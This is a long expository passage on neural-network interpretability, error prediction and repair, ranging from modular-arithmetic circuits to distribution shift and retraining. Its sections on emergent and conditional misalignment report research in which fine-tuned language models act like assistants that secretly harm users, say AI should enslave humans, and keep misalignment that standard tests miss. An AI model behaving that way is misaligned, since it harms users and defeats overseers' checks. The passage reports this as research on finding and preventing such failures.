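On this dial, however, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network instead used five faster dials, on which each step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. If the dials count equally, the total score is

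$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For $c = 7$ the total is 5, and for $c = 8$ it is about −2.

Several kinds of evidence support this interpretation. The network represented the numbers almost entirely as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The products in the formula appeared in the later layers. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. Nobody had designed or expected this method, and nobody had identified it until Nanda's team analysed the weights.

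### The pizza method

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different method. They used remainders after dividing by 59, but the first dial above can illustrate the method. It takes the midpoint between the two marks on the dial instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same remainder lie on one line through the centre, and each remainder has its own line. The network can therefore get the answer from which line the midpoint is on, much as one might identify a slice of pizza.

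The two methods give the same answers but not the same scores. For the midpoint method, the score of an answer on one dial is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right| \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle of the candidate answer. The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. Both 60 + 60 and 32 + 88 equal 120, so both leave 7. In the first case, the two marks coincide and the right answer scores 1. In the second, the marks are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, and the right answer scores only 0.014. The network has to rely on its other dials for that sum. With the clock method, the right answer scores 1 both times.

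Circular patterns in a network's representations are good evidence that it uses the clock method, but it might be using a different one. Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by checking whether the network's scores depended on the distance between the inputs. Changing the architecture could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks seemed to combine methods.

In 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed that there are two methods, arguing that both kinds of network build geometrically equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. The dispute is partly about how much two calculations may differ before they count as different algorithms, a question that no experiment on the network can settle.

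### Shuffling five cards

Researchers have also disagreed about a harder version of the task. Modular addition is an example of group multiplication, in which any two elements of a set combine to give an element of the same set. Shuffling cards is another example. There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and doing any two of these shuffles in a row has the same result as doing one of the 120.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in 2023 that small networks solve this task by turning each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers) and multiplying the matrices. This extends the clock method, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix. Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded instead that its neurons detect cosets, which are sets of shuffles that treat certain cards alike, such as the 24 shuffles that move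 the top card to third place.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because one of the matrices for a shuffle has an entry that is 1 if the shuffle moves the top card to third place and 0 if it doesn't. The activity of a network that used only cosets would therefore also correlate with matrix entries, so we can't use that correlation to tell which explanation is right.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed, and they tested their explanation more strictly than by correlation. They used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without checking every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the proven minimum is too low to be useful. For shuffles of five cards, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other networks, the proven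 minimum was below 95%, even though this was the third attempt to explain a network with one hidden layer.

### Several explanations for the same network

Better evidence might eventually rule out all but one explanation in these disputes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can reliably do this. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, the exclusive-or rule from the shortcut proof. The XOR network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list and test every possible circuit.

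They found many circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, though most people would expect at most one of them to be "the" mechanism. A single circuit also had many valid interpretations. A smaller network shows how this can happen. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, its two hidden neurons are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, where anything above 0.5 counts as true.

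| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit every number in the table. One treats both 1 and 2 as "true" for $h_1$, so the first neuron computes "a or b", the second computes "a and b", and the output combines them into "or, but not and". Another treats only 1 as "true" for $h_1$, so the first neuron has already computed XOR and the last step just passes it on.

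An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations in this case. If researchers run the network on (0, 0) but replace $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1), which is 2, the output is 2, which counts as true. The first interpretation predicts this result, while the second predicts false. Such swaps are the standard test of whether an algorithm matches a network's internal steps. But when Méloux and colleagues applied the test to their trained networks, several incompatible algorithms passed with perfect scores, and a single algorithm could match different groups of neurons.

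XOR has only four possible inputs, which may be why the tests leave room for several explanations. A task with more inputs allows more tests, but it also needs a larger network, and the number of candidate circuits grows very quickly with network size. Denis Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that the problem gets worse if researchers may translate between network and algorithm in any way they like. With complicated enough translations, they matched an algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, because the translations were performing the computation that the explanation attributed to the network. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as reading a feature as a direction, but then the result depends on the assumption that networks store features that way.

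Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or changing what a network does, which is enough for Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach. People who want to understand the mechanism could set stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The problem is similar to the one in Locatello's theorem, where data alone could not determine the factors behind a set of pictures. Here, though, researchers can see every weight, and the ambiguity is in how to summarise them.

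### The cost of searching

Even when researchers agree on what would count as the right circuit, finding it may take too long. A layer of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets, far too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that for many natural versions of the problem, no method is fast on every network unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. One such version is finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's answer. Some versions remain hard even when an approximate solution is enough.

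These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks constructed so that their circuits encode the solutions to difficult puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent on photographs or text to produce such networks. Programs that schedule airline crews routinely solve large problems of a kind that is just as hard in the worst case. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues describe a fast method that removes neurons until the answer changes, which yields a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it needs. Arora's team found its 200-neuron circuits by estimating each neuron's influence, without searching all the subsets. None of this guarantees that the circuits in trained networks are easy to find, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

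Deliberate concealment is a different matter, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some patterns can be undetectable in practice.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Whether better tools could ever let programmers identify the patterns a network learns depends partly on what counts as identifying one. The philosopher Paul Humphreys set a demanding standard in 2009, writing about computer simulations. He called a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning roughly everything that matters for justifying its results. Nobody can keep track of 16 billion parameters, so by this standard a large model may well be permanently opaque to people.

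But the number of relevant elements depends on the question. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to explain why Llama chose one verb form over another. A limit set by human nature also may not apply to a computer program, although people would then have to decide whether to trust the program's explanation.

Anders Søgaard asks which properties of neural networks make them opaque. He distinguishes between being unable to explain why an input leads to an output and being unable to explain how the training data led to the parameters. He tests each property by adding it to a model that people can follow, such as a short decision tree (a series of if-then questions). A small tree remains readable with continuous values or non-linear steps, but not with a million nested questions. Søgaard concludes that size alone causes the first kind of opacity. He attributes the second to incremental training,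 in which the effect of each example depends on what the network has already learned. Even a thorough examination of a trained network therefore may not reveal why training produced it.

Choosing an explanation can be difficult even when a network is small. Méloux's XOR network had only six hidden neurons, and anyone could follow its arithmetic by hand and still not know which algorithm to say it was using.

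Florian Boge separates two dimensions of opacity, how a network changes in response to data and what it has learned as a result, and he considers the second unique to deep learning. The programmers of a climate simulation may be unable to follow every step, but they know that one variable stands for temperature because they gave it that meaning, whereas nobody gives meanings to a neural network's weights. Boge considers talk of a model of the world inside the network a metaphor for the fact that people can interpret the network in ways that suggest new ideas. If he is right, it is unsurprising that several interpretations can fit the same network. A realist could reply that a feature which predicts the effects of new interventions is more than a metaphor, regardless of who named it.

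*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) argues that a model's opacity often doesn't matter, because people don't always need to understand a model to understand the world with its help. A computer can calculate a factorial in two different ways, for example, and a climate scientist whose program needs factorials has no reason to care which one it uses. The limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation, in which a mild preference for similar neighbours produces segregated neighbourhoods. The simulation's rules are completely transparent, but it could not explain why real cities are segregated until researchers had evidence that real people move because of such a preference.

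The blood test for Alzheimer's disease has the same gap, because the link between fragment length and the disease is still unproven. Sullivan accepts that a model's inner workings matter when the question is about the model itself. For example, someone who wants to know how a network will handle 32 + 88 needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), thinks that a network's accurate predictions usually don't explain anything. To understand why something happened, a scientist needs a correct explanation, some justification for accepting it, and the ability to reason with it. A network that predicts a thunderstorm might contain an explanation, but the scientists who trained it typically can't tell whether it does. Beisbart does not deny that networks can help in other ways, such as by providing clues for a fuller investigation,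 and he thinks his view is compatible with much of what optimists like Sullivan have claimed.

Beisbart considers an apparent counterexample from 2023, in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of real planets and then used a formula search to recover Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and supplied Newton's second and third laws as assumptions. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", a phrase that also fits Liu's two-position orbit network.

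## Predicting errors

Programmers can predict how often a network will be wrong without knowing which patterns it uses. They need enough test examples that resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a network has an unknown true error rate $e$, and a programmer measures an error rate of $\hat{e}$ on $n$ new examples. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as the inputs in use, each one is like a toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $e$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

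$$P(|\hat{e} - e| > \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

(The $e$ raised to a power on the right is the constant 2.718.) Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. This margin is cautious because it holds for any error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of only 0.4 points.

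The formula doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to a model with 16 billion parameters and to a decision tree that fits on a page. But the test examples must not have influenced the choice of network. A programmer who tests 1,000 networks and keeps the best one needs a margin of 2.3 points, because that network may have scored highest by chance.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a network fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 10,000 trials, this chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3 in 10,000. A network that passes all 10,000 trials could therefore still fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

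### What the guarantee leaves out

An error rate of 5% could mean that everyone faces a 1 in 20 chance of an error, or that the network is always wrong about one group that makes up 5% of the population. The PubMedCLIP classifier did well on average but often gave false alarms on X-rays from one of its two sources. Programmers can test groups separately, but only the groups they think of. Results for small groups are also imprecise, with a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points for 100 examples.

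The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was tested on and the data it receives in use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical theory for this case, which bounds the change in accuracy by a distance between the distributions of the old data and the new. One such distance is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two distributions.

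In the 90/95 example, making the shortcut random moves the data by a distance of 0.45, so accuracy can change by up to 45 points. The classifier that follows the shortcut loses all 45 points, and one that uses only the intended cue loses none. To predict the loss more precisely, a programmer has to find out which cue the network uses or test the network on the new data.

### Same score, different networks

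Retraining the 90/95 classifier from different starting weights would not help, because following the shortcut gives the best possible test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that many failures have a different cause, which they call underspecification. Several patterns often give equally good test scores, and arbitrary details of training determine which the network uses.

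The simplest case has two cues that always agree in the training data. The slope of the loss for each weight, $-(1-p)\,y\,x_i$, is then the same for both cues, so training changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. This difference doesn't affect the test score, because only the sum of the weights matters while the cues agree. But if the cues point to different labels when the network is used, its output is $w_1 - w_2$ or the negative of that, so the random starting weights determine the answer.

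D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection. They then gave both groups stress tests, which cover conditions that the ordinary test set does not. Some tests used heavily corrupted photographs, and one used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

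| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. The ordinary test score did not help identify the better networks, because its correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was too weak to distinguish from zero. The seed mattered much less for brightness changes and ObjectNet, so underspecification does not affect every kind of shift equally.

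Networks with the same score can also make different mistakes. A typical pair of the ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The researchers found a similar problem in a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They compared ten copies that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. The copies' scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Scores vary more on small samples, and only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

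### When old scores predict new ones

Performance on new data is often more predictable than these results suggest. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods, and plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. On a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100%, the points usually lay close to a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.997 for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.996 for a new version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images taken several years after the training images.

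The two studies are compatible. Miller's models ranged from poor to excellent, and a few points of random variation barely affect a line fitted across such a wide range. D'Amour compared networks with almost identical test scores, so the line predicts almost no difference between them.

The line shows which model is likely to do better on new data, but accuracy can still fall substantially. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise explains that model rankings carry over well from one dataset to another, while accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. In one test, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained well-known network designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

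Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most serious involved tissue samples from breast cancer patients. Hospitals stain and photograph these samples in different ways. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the only cause.

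Someone with unlabelled data from a new hospital can sometimes tell whether accuracy there will follow the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy on old and new data followed a line, agreement followed one with the same slope and position, so programmers could use agreement to estimate accuracy on the new data. When accuracy didn't follow a clear line, as with the tissue samples, agreement didn't either.

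Methods for predicting performance on new data are least reliable where shortcuts are strong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets where a misleading cue correlated strongly with the label. The failure disappeared when the researchers instead split a dataset into groups without such a cue.

Networks with better test scores can even perform worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. This could happen if a network uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and those features then mislead it when the data change.

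An average can also hide such a reversal. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for 70% of patients and lowers it from 80% to 70% for the rest. Average accuracy still rises to 84%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for such groups. They found that in some datasets, models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse on more than half of the new examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on some groups of patients, including those with an enlarged central chest cavity.

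The search selected examples that broke the usual pattern, so the sizes of these groups may not match those among a hospital's patients. But the examples in many of the groups had something recognisable in common, which would be unlikely if the search had only collected random errors.

For language models, even a test on unfamiliar data may predict little about performance on other unfamiliar data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, during fine-tuning on several datasets that differed from the fine-tuning data. After they accounted for performance on the original task, doing well on one of these datasets sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, depending on the model.

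### Forecasting rare failures

A language model that refuses a dangerous request in testing may still answer the same request later, because it chooses words partly at random. It might refuse 9,999 times and give harmful instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures before any have occurred.

For each test request, they measure the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. The researchers assume that for large $n$,

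$$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-k}$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 succeeds once in a million tries and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it continues to do so, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

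Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%.

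The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error in the wider test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the misses must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor often meant a small absolute difference. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

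The researchers tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests and assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests. People trying to misuse a model may change their approach when it refuses. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which behaviour to measure.

### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes a dataset produces a behaviour its designers had no reason to measure. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer was code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to new coding requests.

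It also began to misbehave on topics unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model graded the answers. About 20% were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

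Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. The researchers trained one model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained a third on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it to be insecure, for purposes such as teaching. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because it changed only the apparent reason for writing the code.

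This suggests that the original dataset fits at least two patterns. A model can learn to write insecure code, or it can learn to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users. Either would lower the loss, and a test set of more coding requests could not show which one the model had learned. Training is underspecified here too, and the designers had only the first pattern in mind.

Number lists had the same effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned while it continued number sequences, then removed that instruction and trained a fresh copy on 14,927 of the results. Unlike the filtered lists in the subliminal learning experiments, these lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The new model gave misaligned answers most often when a question's format resembled the training data.

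Others have since found the effect in more models, though not in all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four models, including the much newer Qwen3.5, with secure code as a control. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and tested open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B.

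Several later studies that Betley and colleagues summarise looked for the cause in the models' internal numbers. One used sparse autoencoders and found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Another study found that removing a direction from the representation reduced the misalignment. If one feature contributes to many kinds of harmful behaviour, strengthening it through training on code would affect the other kinds too.

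Researchers found these explanations only after seeing the behaviour, but it may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's representation of a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer who already suspects a problem could use this to choose test questions.

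Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains after training meant to remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions. With a system prompt about coding, which made the questions resemble the original training data, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight.

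Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training data in this research is at least partly artificial, so it is less clear how often ordinary datasets have such effects. But the result surprised even researchers in the field, although anyone could have read all 6,000 examples before training began.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

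Success on hard problems is a poor guide to whether a language model can solve easy ones, though people often use it to predict errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

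The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions of each question, the models' scores fell to an average of 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could get at least one correct answer in every family of related versions, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

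Much of the drop may simply be errors compounding. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. An automated process with many steps has the same problem, even if each step looks reliable.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Users can also take into account that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

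## Correcting errors

A programmer can fix a faulty line of code, and the fault is gone the next time the program runs. In 2026 OpenAI traced one of its models' habits to something close to a faulty line, but deleting it did not remove the habit from models that had already learned it.

### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff then checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

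Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

The rest came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of target answers. The model writes several answers to a request, a reward program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the basic version of the method, the change to the parameters is proportional to

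$$(R - \bar{R})\, \nabla \ln p(\text{answer})$$

where $R$ is the answer's score and $\bar{R}$ is the average score for that request. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every word in a high-scoring answer gets a push, whether or not it earned the score. Over many requests, the pushes add up for words that tend to appear in high-scoring answers.

One of OpenAI's rewards was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company's researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward favoured the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

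Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures such as goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. This is not very surprising, because the same parameters produce answers with and without the instructions. Later supervised training may have spread the habit further, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the reused answers contributed to the spread.

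In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to telling the model not to talk about goblins.

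This case was easy because the symptom was a word that anyone could search for and the company had all its training records. Most repairs start with less information.

### Changing the data

Programmers can sometimes repair a network without knowing which pattern causes its errors, if they have labelled examples of the situations where it fails. In the earlier example, the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, the intended cue agreed with it 90% of the time, and the classifier scored only 50% in a new setting where the shortcut was random. Suppose a fifth of the training examples come from that setting. The shortcut's overall agreement falls to 86%, and retraining lowers its weight from 2.94 to ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. The intended cue keeps its weight of 2.20, so it decides every case where the cues disagree. The retrained classifier scores 90% in both settings.

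Some answers that used to be right are now wrong. In the new setting, 450 of every 1,000 answers change from wrong to right and 50 change from right to wrong. In the old setting, 45 change from wrong to right and 95 from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all examples that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. It is 5% in the new setting, where accuracy rose by 40 points, and 9.5% in the old setting.

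Real updates to language models have the same side effect. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of those included in the comparison. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems that the old versions had solved, or at least 8% in every pair.

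One of their examples is a school mathematics problem about Judy, who teaches 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 gave the correct total, $7,425. The newer Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. Sheng and Lu picked this example because it went wrong, and they studied general updates, not targeted repairs. A targeted repair might do less damage, but anyone who retrains a network still has to check for new errors.

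The number of flips also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with a simple prompt and 11.5% with one that contained a detailed rubric.

One way to reduce negative flips is to train the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that protecting the classes a network already knows can leave it undertrained on newly added ones. Imitation also works against the repair if the old model was right for the wrong reason. The 95 answers lost in the old setting were right only because of the shortcut, so training the new model to keep them would bring the shortcut back.

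To check this kind of repair, programmers need to test the network on new examples from the setting where it failed, and compare each of its answers with the old network's everywhere else. The repair leaves in place any pattern that the new data don't contradict. Filtering can also miss a pattern. In the owl experiments, the student picked up a preference for owls from data that never mentioned them, though nobody has shown that goblins spread that way.

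### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

If programmers know which cue is misleading, they can often correct the error with the data they already have. The standard test is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background in training. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

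Giving each of the four combinations the same total weight in the loss makes every waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The background then agrees with the label exactly half the time, and its average slope at the start of training is zero. Sagawa and colleagues used a related method, group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\, [L(\theta; x, y)]$$

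The weighting alone helped less than one might hope. A large network can memorise the 56 awkward pictures, and once its loss is near zero in every group, the weighting has little further effect. The method did much better when the researchers also limited memorisation, for instance by stopping training early.

Labelling every picture by group takes a lot of work. In 2021 Evan Liu and colleagues avoided most of it by training twice. The first network mostly learns the shortcut, so it tends to misclassify the pictures where the shortcut fails. The second round of training gives the misclassified pictures extra weight. They still needed group labels on a smaller validation set to choose the settings.

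Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) found a method that takes even less computation. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 97.3% | 72.6% |
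| Training twice | Validation set | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The last row comes from a different paper than the others, so the gap of 1.5 points between the bottom two rows means little. The more important result is that last-layer retraining works, which implies that the ordinary network already represented the birds well and merely gave the background too much weight. A new last layer can't supply an intended feature that the representation lacks, as with the fish that image models hardly represented.

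Worst-group accuracy is a good measure for labelled groups, but it can miss other shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues built a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one tended to increase its reliance on the other. The knee X-ray researchers had encountered the same problem.

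### Suppressing a feature

Explanation tools sometimes reveal a cue that nobody suspected. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) statistically analysed the attribution maps of large image collections to find classes with suspicious artefacts, then reduced the network's use of those artefacts. They tried this on ImageNet, photographs of faces and pictures of skin lesions.

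One version of the repair is further training, in which the researchers add the artefact to pictures of other classes too, so that it stops predicting anything. The other changes none of the existing weights and inserts an extra step into the network. If $h$ is the representation of a picture and $v$, with length 1, is the direction that tracks the artefact, the step computes

$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \bar{h})\big)\, v$$

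where $\bar{h}$ is the average representation of pictures without the artefact. Suppose the first number in a representation tracks a logo and is 0.5 on average in pictures without one. A picture with the logo, represented as (3, 2), becomes (0.5, 2), and the later layers no longer receive the signal.

To check the repair, researchers can paste the artefact onto clean pictures and see whether the model's answers still change. They also have to test ordinary accuracy, because a direction rarely encodes only one feature. Repairing CLIP, for example, did harm when researchers deleted too many units. The information that a repair is meant to remove may also remain in another form, as race did in the X-ray representations that Kim and colleagues altered.

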